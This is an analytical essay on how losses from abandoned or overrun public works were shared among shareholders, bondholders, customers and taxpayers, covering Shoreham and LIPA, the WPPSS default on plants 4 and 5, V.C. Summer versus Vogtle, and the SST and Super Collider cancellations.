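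The takeover also shifted the risk of future losses from shareholders to customers. LILCO's common shareholders received about $2.5 billion when they left. LIPA was financed entirely with debt, so if its revenue fell short, it had no dividends to cut and would have to raise rates. The Assembly also calculated that LIPA was effectively borrowing $502 million to hold down rates for the first ten years, and that customers would repay this money with interest over 35 years.

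Newsday reported that LIPA expected to pay off the last of the 1998 debt in 2026. It based this on an item in LIPA's accounts called the "acquisition adjustment", which stood at $321 million at the end of 2023. But the adjustment is the part of the purchase price that exceeded the value of the net assets LIPA acquired, not a debt. LIPA reduces it by a fixed amount each year, and its *Basic Financial Statements and Required Supplementary Information* (2026) schedules the last reduction for October 2026. The balance had fallen to $42.7 million by June 30, according to LIPA's *Quarterly Unaudited Financial Report* (2026), so it has probably now reached zero or come close.

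That would not mean LIPA had repaid the money it borrowed. Its long-term debt was $8.8 billion in June 2026, more than the takeover's initial total. Much of this debt paid for later work on the network, but LIPA has also replaced older bonds with new ones, so there is no clear date when customers finish paying for LILCO.

One debt that clearly comes from Shoreham is still being repaid. Local governments had overtaxed the plant for years, and under a settlement in 2000 LIPA gave customers $458 million in rebates and credits. It borrowed the money, and Suffolk County's customers have been repaying it since 2003 through a surcharge on their bills. They still owed $174.5 million in June 2026. The balance fell by about $46 million in 2025, and at that pace they will be paying until about 2030.

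### Did the state have to rescue LILCO?

The state could have forced a takeover of LILCO, so defenders of the settlement would be wrong on the law to argue that it could close Shoreham only by keeping the company solvent. In 1986 an expert panel estimated that public ownership could save customers about $3 billion over 15 years. But the commission's staff warned in 1988 that a hostile takeover might take years and that LIPA could owe almost $1 billion of LILCO's deferred taxes. The state would also have had to pay for whatever it seized.

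Letting LILCO go bankrupt would have been riskier for anyone who wanted Shoreham closed, because the company's creditors would have had a claim on a finished reactor that was about to receive its license, and good reason to run it. Protecting LILCO's solvency was therefore probably the quickest way to close the plant, and LILCO was unlikely to agree to the closure without that protection.

Critics objected mainly to how much protection investors received. Some Long Islanders called the settlement a "sweetheart deal", and the State Comptroller noted that customers had no part in LILCO's decisions and never benefited from the plant. Public Utilities Fortnightly complained in 1996 that LILCO's investors were hoping the public takeover would rescue them a second time. The criticism has some merit, because LILCO had already survived a $1.4 billion disallowance, and a bankruptcy court would probably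 have cancelled many or all of the shares that LIPA later bought. The federal government and a local contractors' association joined a court challenge to the closure itself, but New York's highest court upheld the settlement in *Citizens for an Orderly Energy Policy, Inc. v. Cuomo*.

Many of the customers who paid for the closure had also demanded it. At the hearings on the racketeering settlement, some of them argued that the public should not subsidize LILCO's management. But according to Weinstein, the plaintiffs' main theme was that Shoreham must close, and their lawyer said most of the customers who had sued would be satisfied with the money only if the plant closed.

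## Why did WPPSS bondholders lose on two cancelled plants and not on the others?

In the early 1970s the Washington Public Power Supply System (WPPSS), a public agency in Washington State, began a program that grew to five nuclear plants, of which it finished only plant 2. The agency had no shareholders, so the cost of the other four could fall only on lenders or on electricity customers. Customers paid for plants 1 and 3. On plants 4 and 5, WPPSS defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds after courts voided the contracts that would have made customers pay. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Staff Report on the Investigation in the Matter of Transactions in Washington* (1988) describes the default as the largest in the history of municipal bonds.

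Bondholders lost on plants 4 and 5 but not on plants 1 and 3 because different parties had guaranteed the bonds. Engineering explains little of the difference, since plant 4 was a duplicate of plant 1 on the same site and plant 5 was a duplicate of plant 3. The newer pair ran about 18 months behind the older one.

### Two ways to guarantee a bond

Local public utilities formed WPPSS in 1957 to build power stations for them. It had no retail customers and no power to tax. Before the nuclear program it had built only a small hydroelectric project and a steam plant that ran on heat from a federal reactor. It raised money with revenue bonds, which a public body repays only from the income of a named project. An unfinished plant has no income, so lenders wanted someone else to promise repayment.

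For plants 1, 2 and 3, the promise came from the Bonneville Power Administration, the federal agency that sells cheap electricity from dams in the Pacific Northwest. It worked through an arrangement called net billing. Suppose a local utility owes WPPSS $1 million for its share of a plant and owes Bonneville $3 million for electricity. The utility pays WPPSS the $1 million, and Bonneville reduces the utility's electricity bill to $2 million. The utility still pays $3 million in total, and Bonneville recovers the missing $1 million by raising rates for all its customers. Bonneville bore this cost even if WPPSS never finished the plant.

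In 1973 an organization of the region's public utilities asked WPPSS to build more plants. Bonneville could not enter into further net-billing agreements, so 88 utilities guaranteed plants 4 and 5 themselves. Bonneville encouraged them to join by announcing in June 1976 that it could not promise to meet all their power needs after mid-1983. Each utility signed the same take-or-pay contract, in its strictest form, agreeing to buy a share of the plants' "project capability" and to pay its share of the costs "whether or not any of the Projects are completed, operable or operating". If one utility defaulted, the others had to cover its share, up to a limit.

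The utilities owed nothing until a plant was running, until July 1988, or until a year after a cancellation, whichever came first. Until then, WPPSS had to sell more bonds to pay the interest on those it had already sold.

### How the cost outgrew the borrowing

WPPSS originally expected plants 4 and 5 to cost about $2.25 billion together. The SEC's figures show how the estimate changed:

| Date of estimate | Combined cost of plants 4 and 5 |
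|---|---|
| January 1975 | $2.2 billion |
| January 1977 | $3.6 billion |
| January 1979 | $4.7 billion |
| July 1980 | $7.6 billion |
| November 1980 (not published) | $9.9 billion |
| May 1981 | $11.8 billion |

Managers kept budgets "tight but attainable" because they thought contractors would spend whatever a looser budget allowed. According to WPPSS's own risk analysis, the July 1980 budgets had only a 20 percent chance of being met, but the prospectus for that month's bond sale left this out. In November 1980 the staff estimated that the five plants together would cost $4.4 billion more than the budgets adopted that summer. The managing director rejected the estimate and its method, and WPPSS disclosed an increase of only $1.38 billion. It then sold another $400 million of bonds for plants 4 and 5.

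The interest rate WPPSS paid also rose, from about 6 percent on the first bonds in 1977 to more than 12 percent on some of those it sold in December 1980. Each new forecast of the region's electricity demand was lower than the one before, and actual demand was lower still.

Many investors kept buying because of the guarantee. In November 1979 Merrill Lynch held a meeting about its unit investment trusts, which are fixed portfolios of bonds sold mainly to individuals. One analyst wanted to stop buying the bonds for plants 4 and 5, and others shared his doubts about the demand forecasts. The trusts' buyer replied that they needed the bonds' high yield to compete, and that WPPSS might be unable to sell any more if Merrill Lynch withdrew. The analyst responsible for WPPSS argued that the take-or-pay contracts secured the bonds and that such contracts had long been enforced in Washington. Merrill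 Lynch kept buying. A few weeks later, the WPPSS analyst wrote in a draft memo that take-or-pay contracts "of this magnitude" were untested.

Unit investment trusts eventually held about a quarter of the bonds. The two main rating agencies kept their ratings at A1 and A+ throughout the four years of sales, and relied on WPPSS's lawyers to judge whether the contracts were valid. The bond insurer AMBAC stopped insuring new bonds for plants 4 and 5 in mid-1979, partly because of concerns about their quality, but kept insuring bonds for plants 1, 2 and 3 into 1981.

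The new budgets of May 1981 ended the program. WPPSS needed to borrow $11.1 billion in total for plants 4 and 5 and had raised $2.25 billion in 14 sales over four years. At that pace, raising the rest would have taken another 16 years. Its managing director recommended a moratorium on construction on May 29, and work never resumed. The banks that sold the bonds said they could sell more only if the utilities started paying half the interest. Utilities with about 30 percent of the shares said they were unlikely to agree unless the whole region shared the burden. The region could not agree even to pay for preserving the unfinished plants, and WPPSS cancelled them on January 22, 1982.

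Plant 4 was then about 24 percent complete and plant 5 about 16 percent. WPPSS had spent almost as much on them as it had originally expected to spend on two finished plants. Repaying the bonds with interest would cost about $7.2 billion.

### Why "project capability" was not electricity

The cancellation made the utilities' payments due a year later, and many utilities refused to pay. In May 1982 Chemical Bank, the trustee for the bondholders, asked a Washington court to rule that they must pay. The trial judge agreed, but in June 1983 the state's supreme court reversed his decision, seven to two. The ruling covered 28 Washington cities and public utility districts, which together were responsible for about 68 percent of the payments.

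In *Chemical Bank v. WPPSS* (1983), the Supreme Court of Washington started from the principle that a local government has only the powers the legislature has granted it, expressly or by necessary implication. If a power is in doubt, the local government does not have it. The court therefore looked for a statute that could have authorized the contracts.

State law clearly allowed the utilities to buy electricity, but the agreement required them to pay even if the plants produced none. It defined project capability as the power, "if any", that the plants could generate, including times when they could generate none. The court said that "the unconditional obligation to pay for no electricity is hardly the purchase of electricity" and called the agreement a guarantee of WPPSS's bonds in exchange for a share of whatever power the plants might generate.

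The utilities also had legal authority to build or acquire a power plant, but they did not own any part of these two. WPPSS owned all of plant 4 and 90 percent of plant 5, and a private company, Pacific Power & Light, owned the other 10 percent of plant 5. The court considered whether the utilities had enough control over the plants to make up for their lack of ownership. A committee represented them, but most of WPPSS's proposals took effect automatically unless 20 percent of the participants objected within 15 days. The court concluded that the committee had served as a "rubber stamp".

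Chemical Bank argued that the utilities' power to provide electricity must include a power to pay for it. It relied on a 1960 case in which the court had let Seattle commit city revenue to a regional sewage agency. The court replied that Seattle was paying for a service as it received it, whereas these utilities had to pay even if they received nothing. Lenders might well have insisted on that guarantee, but this did not give the utilities the legal authority to make it.

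The law under which the utilities had set up WPPSS did not authorize the agreement either, because it allowed them to buy only "electric energy". Another Washington statute allowed public utilities to develop nuclear plants jointly, but it required each utility to own a share and made each responsible only for its own debts, while the WPPSS agreement made them cover one another's defaults. WPPSS had used the joint-development statute for Pacific Power's share of plant 5 but not for the 88 utilities.

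The contracts were therefore *ultra vires*, or beyond the utilities' legal powers, and void. The same promise might have been valid elsewhere. The court listed six states, including South Carolina, with laws that expressly allowed local governments to pay for a power project whether or not it was finished, but Washington had no such law.

### How the other 60 utilities escaped

The remaining utilities were mostly rural cooperatives and public utilities in Oregon and Idaho. Idaho's supreme court voided the contracts of five Idaho cities in September 1983 because the contracts violated the state's constitutional limit on debt. But in March 1984, Oregon's supreme court held that 11 Oregon utilities did have authority to sign them.

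That did not save the bondholders' claim, because Chemical Bank had sued all 88 utilities in a Washington court. In November 1984, the majority opinion in *Chemical Bank v. WPPSS* (Rosellini, 1984) released the remaining utilities on two grounds. The first was commercial frustration, which can excuse parties from a contract when an event they did not cause destroys its purpose. Without the Washington utilities' 68 percent share, the others could not have financed the plants or even paid to close them down. The second was mutual mistake, because everyone had wrongly assumed that the Washington utilities had the power to sign.

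The bondholders also argued that the utilities should not be allowed to deny a promise on which investors had relied. Rosellini answered that the promise concerned a question of law, which investors could have asked a court to settle beforehand. The bondholders then asked for their money back, arguing that the utilities had benefited from it. He rejected this too, because the money had gone to WPPSS "and no further". In 1985 the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

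### Critics and defenders of the rulings

Four law review articles had criticized the court's first decision by the time it issued its second in 1984. Their titles included "A Case of Judicial Meltdown" and "The Questionable Use of the Ultra Vires Doctrine". Justice Utter cited all four in his dissent. He argued that the court had abandoned its tradition of reading cities' powers broadly, and had relied on tax cases to do so. He predicted that local governments would need explicit permission from the legislature or a court for any unusual project and would find it harder to borrow.

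Utter had also argued in 1983 that the utilities had bought a possibility of power, like an option on oil. An option can be a sensible purchase even if it turns out to be worthless, and the buyer is not entitled to a refund. Courts in several other states had upheld contracts with similar terms. He also objected that the majority had decided without a trial how much control the utilities had. The bondholders contended that the 20 utilities belonging to WPPSS held 88 percent of its votes.

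The best defense of the rulings is that the legislature had provided a lawful way to share a nuclear plant, with protections for customers, and the utilities and WPPSS did not use it. In a concurring opinion, Justice Dore added that the constitution limited how much debt a city could take on without a public vote. The small town of McCleary had committed itself to almost 36 times that limit without one. Dore also thought that buyers of revenue bonds had accepted the risk that there would be no revenue.

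The rulings' defenders seem to have the better argument that the utilities lacked the power to sign the contracts, at least under the court's strict rule. The rulings are harder to defend on who should have borne the losses. The utilities had asked for the plants and would have received the power if WPPSS had finished them, so the claim that the utilities got no benefit from the bondholders' money is odd. Testing the contracts in court would also have been much easier for WPPSS and its lawyers than for individual investors, few of whom could realistically have done it before buying a bond.

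### What the lawyers knew

Two law firms vouched for the contracts. Wood Dawson was a New York firm that specialized in municipal bonds, and Houghton Cluck was a Seattle firm that had worked for WPPSS since its formation. At each bond sale, they stated that they had examined 72 of the 88 contracts and considered them valid. The SEC found that they had examined all 88 and were unwilling to vouch for the other 16, in ten cases because they doubted whether the utility had the authority to sign.

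The lawyers told neither investors nor the utilities about these doubts. They said disclosure was unnecessary because the other utilities would have to cover any that could not pay, and the 16 utilities in question accounted for only about 4 percent of the plants' output. The prospectuses continued to say that every participant was obligated to pay. A senior analyst at Moody's wrongly assumed that the lawyers had examined only 72 contracts.

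In January 1975 Houghton Cluck advised that Idaho's cities "should not be allowed in". At a meeting that March, the lawyers and others tentatively decided to bring a test case, so that a court would rule on the cities' authority before anyone relied on it. Houghton Cluck dropped the idea within about a week. It told the cities' attorneys that there was no time, that the cities did have authority, and that if a court disagreed, the cities would not have to pay. The project's backers also had a political reason to include utilities outside Washington, because they hoped Congress would let Bonneville buy the plants' output and a wider group could win more votes.

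The Washington utilities mattered far more, but the lawyers testified that they had never considered a test case for them. They regarded the promise to pay even if the plants produced no power as one term of an ordinary power purchase contract. The SEC did not find that the lawyers knew the contracts were invalid, but they had received warnings. In 1973 Houghton Cluck had noted possible legal obstacles to borrowing against guarantees from local governments that were not WPPSS members. Some of Bonneville's industrial customers, which were negotiating to buy part of the plants' output, later told the firm that a similar promise would turn their own contract into a loan guarantee, which the terms of their corporate bonds prohibited.

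The lawyers had been more careful on earlier power projects in the region, bringing test cases or asking for changes in the law when they were uncertain. Only one previous WPPSS project had required utilities to pay for a plant that might never run. It was a small hydroelectric project guaranteed entirely by WPPSS members, who could be seen as paying for a plant of their own. If WPPSS had lost a test case over plants 4 and 5, the project would have been delayed and perhaps ended, but bondholders would have kept their money.

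The SEC closed its investigation in 1988 without taking action against anyone. It cited the difficulty of assigning responsibility, the cost of a case, and the private lawsuits already under way.

### How much did bondholders recover?

Since the contracts were void, investors sued for misrepresentation instead. The defendants included WPPSS, the utilities, Bonneville, Washington State, engineers, financial advisers and lawyers. The trial began in Tucson in September 1988 and had reached only its first witness when the last defendants settled. In September 1989, a federal judge approved settlements of more than $580 million, on top of nearly $107 million he had approved earlier (*In Re Wash. Public Power Supply Sys. SEC. Lit*, United States District Court, D. Arizona, 1989). He put the total at over $690 million before interest.

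The trade newspaper The Bond Buyer has reported that bondholders got about 10 cents on the dollar, which seems much too low for a settlement of that size. The figures can be reconciled by asking what the $690 million is a percentage of:

| Compared with | Amount | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Investors' losses as calculated for the lawsuit | about $1.4 billion | almost 50% |
| Face value of the bonds | $2.25 billion | 31% |
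| Face value plus all future interest | $7.2 billion | 10% |

The first amount follows from the judge's remark that the settlements approached half of the calculated losses. The 10-cent figure understates the recovery, probably because it counts decades of interest that investors had not yet earned when the plants were cancelled. The 31 percent figure is closer to what lenders usually mean by a recovery rate.

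The 31 percent recovery was far below the 80 percent average for project loans, even before accounting for the delay. At an interest rate of 10 percent, $690 million received six years after the default was worth about $390 million on the day of default, or 17 percent of the bonds' face value. Legal costs reduced the recovery further. The fund that held money for bondholders had advanced more than $51 million for the plaintiffs' expenses, and the judge had yet to rule on their lawyers' fees. He also had not decided how to divide the money between people who still held the bonds and people who had sold them at a loss, so some bondholders may have received much less than 31 cents on the dollar.

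More than 600 people wrote to the judge, nearly all of them dissatisfied. Some had put their life savings into the bonds, and many thought he could reverse the Washington rulings. He explained that he had no such power and that the investors might have lost at trial, where their main federal claim would have required proof of deceit or recklessness.

The settlements shifted part of the loss back to the public. Utility customers presumably paid some of it, and Washington State was among those that settled, though insurers covered some defendants. Utter had warned in 1984 that the rulings would expose all of the state's residents to investors' claims, including residents of places that had refused to join the project.

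### Why Bonneville kept paying

WPPSS had sold about $6.2 billion of bonds for plants 1, 2 and 3. It also stopped work on plants 1 and 3, but Bonneville continued to meet its obligations on all three. In 1970, Congress had authorized Bonneville to acquire the plants' output through net billing, so there was much less doubt about its authority to take on those obligations. Bonneville could also afford to meet them, because it could spread the cost over its sales of cheap hydroelectricity.

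The net-billing agreements still depended partly on contracts with local utilities, and Utter thought the court's reasoning might threaten them too. But in April 1983 a federal judge in Oregon had concluded that these utilities had to pay only for power they received, and that Bonneville bore the risk of an unfinished plant. The Supreme Court of Washington noted that the utilities' agreements could apparently count as ordinary purchases of electricity.

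Lenders to plants 4 and 5 had a promise from 88 utilities with hundreds of thousands of customers, and it was as unconditional as lawyers could make it. The promise was unenforceable because the largest signers had no authority to make it, so the number of customers behind it and their ability to pay did not protect the lenders.

Bonneville's liability also gave it a reason to watch the spending. It had employees at the construction sites, and in 1977 it asked for an independent analysis of whether WPPSS could meet its budgets. In August 1980 it made sure that a prospectus for plant 1 disclosed how unlikely WPPSS was to do so, a month after WPPSS had left the same warning out of the prospectus for plants 4 and 5. The 88 utilities' committee took little part in major decisions until late 1980, when WPPSS asked the utilities to take on more risk. Closer supervision did not save plants 1 and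 3, though, and Bonneville's customers paid for them through their rates. Those customers included the public utilities that had escaped paying for plants 4 and 5.

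## Why was V.C. Summer abandoned and Vogtle finished?

When the reactor builder Westinghouse filed for bankruptcy in March 2017, it was building four reactors of the same design, the AP1000, two at the V.C. Summer plant in South Carolina and two at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. V.C. Summer's owners stopped work four months later, after spending about $9 billion. Vogtle's owners continued and had both reactors running by April 2024, seven years late. The two projects had similar cost forecasts in 2017, so engineering does little to explain why only one was finished, and ownership and state law seem to have mattered more.

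### How the bankruptcy moved the overruns

Westinghouse had agreed to build all four reactors at fixed prices, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Rising Costs and Delays Doom New Nuclear Reactors in South Carolina* (2017). Bankruptcy allowed it to reject those contracts, which left the plants' owners to pay most of the overruns. Westinghouse's Japanese parent, Toshiba, had guaranteed the contracts, but it was in financial trouble too and negotiated a limit on what it would pay.

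The table shows where the two projects stood in mid-2017:

| | V.C. Summer | Vogtle |
|---|---|---|
| Owners | South Carolina Electric & Gas (SCE&G), 55%; Santee Cooper, 45% | Georgia Power, 45.7%; three public and cooperative utilities, 54.3% |
| Spent so far | about $9 billion | about $4.4 billion by Georgia Power alone |
| Share complete | about 64% | about two-thirds |
| Forecast construction cost | $17.9 billion | $8.8 billion for Georgia Power, which implies about $19 billion in all |
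| Toshiba's payments | $2.2 billion | $3.7 billion |
| Federal loan guarantees | none | $8.3 billion, later raised to $12 billion |

The completion figures probably count engineering and equipment purchases as well as construction. Lee and Little, two members of a state advisory council, toured V.C. Summer in 2024. Their *Evaluation of the Site Conditions of the Cancelled Units* (2024) put Unit 2, the reactor that was further along, at about 48 percent complete and Unit 3 at much less.

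Toshiba owed the owners its payments whether or not construction continued, Construction Equipment Guide reported, so the money reduced their losses but gave them no reason to keep building. Power Magazine's *SCANA, Santee Cooper Abandon V.C. Summer AP1000 Nuclear Units, Citing High Costs* reports that SCE&G's share of the cost had risen to $9.9 billion, $2.2 billion above the fixed price its regulator had approved, and that the company expected $1.1 billion from Toshiba, about half of the overrun.

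### The partner that walked away

Santee Cooper, which is owned by the state of South Carolina, decided first. Its board voted on July 31 to stop construction. It had spent $4.7 billion on construction and interest, and it expected finishing to cost its customers another $6.7 billion, for a total of $11.4 billion. Delays had more than doubled the interest it expected to pay, and it has no shareholders to absorb a loss.

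SCE&G, a private utility owned by SCANA, had been considering a plan to finish Unit 2 and abandon Unit 3, at a cost of $7.1 billion. One reactor would have given it about 1,117 megawatts, not much less than the 1,229 it expected from its 55 percent share of two. But the plan depended on Santee Cooper continuing to pay its share. SCANA looked for another partner and found none, so it was "more or less forced to cancel", in the words of the American Nuclear Society's *SCANA, Santee Cooper Halt V. C. Summer Nuclear Plant Construction*.

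Both utilities also expected to lose a federal tax credit worth more than $2 billion to the project, because only reactors running by the end of 2020 qualified. Congress removed the deadline in February 2018, six months after the utilities stopped construction.

Vogtle had a stronger lead owner. Georgia Power's parent, Southern Company, already ran nuclear plants and took over management of the site from Westinghouse. When costs rose again in 2018 and the smaller owners hesitated, Georgia Power kept them in the project by agreeing to pay more than its share of some future overruns. Cancelling would also have required the company to repay its federally guaranteed loans within five years.

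### What South Carolina promised a utility that gave up

South Carolina's legislature passed the Base Load Review Act in 2007 to make large power plants easier to finance. The act let a utility ask the state's Public Service Commission to approve a plant before construction. Approval settled in advance that the plant was "used and useful" and that its cost was prudent, provided the utility kept to the approved budget and schedule. The utility could then raise rates during construction to cover its financing costs. If it abandoned the plant, it could still recover what it had spent, with a return, if it showed that abandoning the plant was prudent.

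Georgia, like South Carolina, allowed customers to be charged during construction. The Georgia Public Service Commission's *Order Adopting Stipulation* (2023) records that this reduced Vogtle's approved cost from $6.447 billion to $6.113 billion because less interest built up, though customers paid earlier. South Carolina's law was unusual in its promise about abandoned plants.

Suppose a utility has spent $5 billion on a plant, needs another $5 billion to finish it, and the finished plant would be worth $4 billion. The utility should stop, because finishing would lose another $1 billion. But if customers pay only for plants that run, stopping costs shareholders $5 billion, while finishing lets them recover all $10 billion, so they will want to finish. The Base Load Review Act removed this problem by letting shareholders recover what they had already spent if they stopped.

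The act also reduced shareholders' losses when a utility stopped too late. If the same utility spent $5 billion when it should have stopped at $2 billion, it would still recover the other $3 billion and earn a return on the full $5 billion, unless the commission found that it had acted imprudently. SCE&G's customers had paid about $1.4 billion through higher bills by the time of the halt, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *VC Summer project restart challenged*.

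SCE&G's managers were warned well before Westinghouse's bankruptcy. Bechtel, an engineering company the owners had hired to review the project, told them by early 2016 that the official completion dates were unrealistic. But SCANA's executives kept telling regulators and investors that the work was on track. Savannah River Site Watch, a local group critical of the project, notes that two SCE&G officials and two Westinghouse officials were later convicted of felonies. SCANA's former chief executive, Kevin Marsh, pleaded guilty to fraud, and a federal judge sentenced him to two years in prison.

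### Who paid for V.C. Summer

When SCE&G stopped construction, it relied on the act to ask the commission to let it collect $4.9 billion over 60 years. The return on the unpaid balance was essential to this request. Without it, 60 equal annual installments would have been worth only 17 cents on the dollar at an interest rate of 10 percent. The public was furious, and SCE&G soon withdrew the request so that state officials could finish investigating, as World Nuclear News' *SCE&G withdraws petition to scrap Summer project* reported. In 2018 the legislature temporarily cut the company's electricity rates by about 15 percent.

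That left SCANA in serious financial trouble, and the Virginia utility Dominion Energy bought it in January 2019. Dominion agreed not to charge customers for about $2.4 billion of the project's cost. The commission let it collect the remaining $2.8 billion over 20 years, plus a return. Customers therefore had to pay for slightly more than half of SCE&G's investment, although the act had appeared to entitle the company to recover all of it. In 2025 the charge still made up 5.22 percent of their bills.

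Dominion also promised about $2 billion in refunds over as many as 20 years. About half was Toshiba's guarantee money, which SCE&G had received on behalf of the project, and the rest returned part of what customers had paid during construction. Dominion later paid a $25 million civil penalty to settle a federal lawsuit over SCANA's conduct, according to the American Nuclear Society's *V.C. Summer update*.

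Santee Cooper sets its own rates, so the commission could not split the utility's loss between customers and shareholders. Its customers kept repaying its bonds. They sued, and in 2020 they won a $520 million settlement, with $320 million from Dominion and $200 million from Santee Cooper. Customers as a group gained little from Santee Cooper's part, since they would have to fund it themselves. States Newsroom's *Decision on potential $2.7B sale of SC nuclear reactors* (2026) puts Santee Cooper's share of the project debt at $3.6 billion and reports that customers are still paying for it. Members of rural electric cooperatives, which buy their power from Santee Cooper, cover about 70 percent of the cost.

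### Georgia's decision to continue

Georgia Power asked its commission in August 2017 to approve a new budget and schedule for Vogtle. It also wanted the commission to recognize that the company could recover all prudent spending, even if Toshiba failed to pay or Congress let the tax credits expire.

The commission's public-interest staff, who argue cases on behalf of the public, concluded that finishing Vogtle was "no longer economic" even ignoring past spending. They calculated a break-even cost, the most Georgia Power could spend in total before cancelling would have been better for its customers. *Commissioner Advisory Staff Recommendations* (Sewell, Epps and colleagues, 2017), a memo from the commissioners' own advisers, reports this as $8.9 billion, with $5.7 billion for construction and $3.2 billion for financing. Georgia Power's forecast for both was about $12.2 billion. The advisers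 accepted the staff's figure and recommended treating anything above it as unreasonable.

Other parties disagreed about how much electricity Georgia would need. A witness for two community groups called the demand forecasts behind the project "woefully inaccurate" and said solar power and energy efficiency would be cheaper. He recommended suspending construction and preserving the site in case it was needed later. Georgia Power replied that renewable energy could not replace a plant that runs around the clock. Industrial customers wanted the reactors finished, even though they would have to help pay for them. The nuclear industry's trade association praised the reactors' clean and steady output but offered no evidence on whether the new budget made sense.

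On December 21, 2017, the commissioners voted unanimously to continue, on terms set out in *Motion VCM 17* (Echols, 2017). Tim Echols, who proposed the terms, had also written a measure that August allowing the commission to revise or rescind its orders if Georgia Power abandoned the project, Power Magazine reported. The advisers had recommended against promising in advance that the company could recover its costs after a cancellation. Georgia Power therefore had less assurance than SCE&G that customers would pay if it stopped, and more reason to finish.

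The commission accepted a construction budget of $7.3 billion for Georgia Power, after subtracting Toshiba's payments, but did not rule that the new spending was prudent. Once the reactors were nearly complete, Georgia Power would have to prove that any construction cost above $5.68 billion was justified. Under an earlier agreement, the company would also earn a lower return on shareholders' money if it missed certain dates. The commission gave Georgia Power more generous terms for the future than its staff had advised, but it could still make shareholders pay for further mistakes.

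### What Vogtle cost

Vogtle's Unit 3 began commercial operation in July 2023 and Unit 4 in April 2024. The original schedule had them starting in April 2016 and April 2017, and the 2017 schedule had moved those dates to November 2021 and November 2022. The two reactors cost about $35 billion, including all four owners' spending, their financing costs and the work that Toshiba's money paid for.

Georgia Power's own construction costs exceeded the $7.3 billion budget by about $2.8 billion. In 2018 the company said its shareholders would bear $694 million of the increase. It reserved the right to ask customers for the other $2.1 billion, but in 2023 it settled with the commission's staff and several customer groups. The settlement added $7.562 billion to the rate base, which was the 2017 budget plus $269 million for pandemic costs, property taxes and the cost of monitoring the project:

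| Georgia Power's construction costs, after Toshiba's payments | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | $7.6 billion | 75% |
| Shareholders | about $2.5 billion | 25% |
| Total | about $10.1 billion | 100% |

Shoreham's customers also paid three-quarters of that plant's construction cost, but Georgia Power's customers got two working reactors for their money. The table understates what Georgia Power's customers paid, because they also covered most of the financing costs during construction. Vogtle's other owners have no outside shareholders, so their customers had to pay nearly all of those owners' share of the cost.

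### Was Georgia right to finish?

The $4.4 billion that Georgia Power had already spent by 2017 was a sunk cost and should not affect the judgment of whether to finish Vogtle. The company then expected to spend about $4.4 billion more on construction, but it spent about $7.2 billion before financing costs, or roughly $7,100 per kilowatt of its share of the reactors. These figures include the work paid for with Toshiba's money, because Georgia Power could have kept that money if it had stopped.

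The case for cancelling looks stronger on the evidence available in 2017. The staff's analysis excluded sunk costs and found that finishing would cost customers over $3 billion more than it was worth, even if the project stayed on budget. The project had repeatedly exceeded its budgets, so another overrun was likely. Georgia Power's construction costs eventually reached $10.1 billion after subtracting Toshiba's payments, $4.4 billion above the staff's break-even level.

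The best argument for finishing Vogtle is that the break-even calculation depended on forecasts of electricity demand and fuel prices decades ahead. In 2017, US electricity demand had been flat for ten years and natural gas was cheap. Demand has since grown quickly in Georgia, and a reactor that may run for 60 years or more could have value the staff did not count. Vogtle also emits no carbon dioxide, which counted for little in a calculation limited to customers' bills. But these benefits would have to be worth several billion dollars to reverse the staff's result, and the commissioners could not have known in 2017 that demand would grow.

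V.C. Summer's owners have a good case that they were right to stop, although they should probably have done it sooner. In 2017 they expected construction to cost another $8.9 billion. If they had exceeded that forecast by as much as Georgia Power exceeded its own, they would have needed nearly $15 billion. SCE&G's plan to finish only Unit 2 might have been more defensible, but its cost estimate came from the same period and was probably too low as well.

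### What the unfinished reactors are worth now

South Carolina's electricity demand has grown too, and buyers have become interested in the abandoned site. Santee Cooper now owns the reactors and equipment, because SCE&G gave up its share after the halt. When Santee Cooper invited bids in January 2025, more than 70 potential bidders responded. It chose Brookfield Asset Management, a large investment firm that had joined the uranium company Cameco in buying Westinghouse in 2023.

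Santee Cooper announced the main terms in December 2025. If Brookfield commits to finishing the reactors, it will pay $2.7 billion in cash. Santee Cooper will also receive up to a quarter of the completed plant without paying any more construction costs, though this share could shrink if the project becomes too expensive. The cash would repay all but about $1 billion of Santee Cooper's debt for the project.

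As of late 2026, Brookfield has not committed. It completed an initial feasibility stage in June. A first cost estimate is expected at the end of 2027, and Santee Cooper says a final decision is planned for the first quarter of 2028. Brookfield also needs a company willing to operate the reactors and new federal licenses, because the old ones ended in 2019. It has selected a joint venture with a startup called The Nuclear Company to manage construction, according to World Nuclear News' *Brookfield and The Nuclear Company target VC Summer project*, and it plans to apply for federal loans.

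The equipment has lasted better than many people expected. Lee and Little found a site that looked as if work had stopped a few months earlier, with warehouses full of parts and workers still maintaining the emergency generators. However, they spent only three hours there and did not check the quality records. Savannah River Site Watch argues that these records may be the bigger problem, because a nuclear part is of little use without proof of how it was made and stored. Federal inspectors stopped monitoring the site in 2019, so a new owner may have to retest or replace many parts that look sound.

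The site's value also depends on what a new plant would cost. Westinghouse's chief executive said in 2025 that new AP1000s would cost at least $7.5 billion each, or $15 billion for two. At that price, a buyer should pay $2.7 billion for the unfinished pair only if it can complete them for less than $12.3 billion, ignoring any time saved. If new reactors cost as much as Vogtle's, the unfinished ones could be worth far more. They are also easier to finish now that Vogtle is complete, because engineers have drawings of a working AP1000, although Southern Company would have to agree to share some of those drawings.

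Even if the sale goes through, it will recover only a small part of the original loss. The $2.7 billion is 30 percent of the $9 billion the owners spent, but they will have waited more than ten years for it. Discounted at 8 percent a year, it would have been worth about $1.2 billion when construction stopped, or 13 percent of their spending. Santee Cooper's possible share of the finished plant would add to that value, and the chance that Brookfield withdraws reduces it.

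The money would go to Santee Cooper, even though SCE&G and its customers paid for more than half of the work. Savannah River Site Watch has argued that Dominion's customers should be among the first to be compensated from any sale. Under the 2019 order, those customers will be paying for the reactors until about 2039.

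## Who pays when Congress cancels a project it funds?

Congress can stop a project it funds by refusing to provide the next year's money. In 1971 it ended the supersonic transport (SST), an airliner meant to fly faster than sound. In 1993 it ended the Superconducting Super Collider, a machine for physics experiments that was under construction in Texas. Federal taxpayers had financed most of the work on both projects, so they bore most of the loss, and they also paid to close the projects down.

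| | Supersonic transport | Super Collider |
|---|---|---|
| Spent before the halt | nearly $1 billion | about $2 billion, including Texas's share |
| Estimated cost to continue | $300 million over two years, for prototypes | $9–11 billion to finish |
| Deciding vote | Senate, 51–46, March 1971 | House, 282–143, October 1993 |
| Closing costs | $97 million (House) or $156 million (Senate) | $568 million, plus a settlement with Texas |

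### An airliner that failed its own tests

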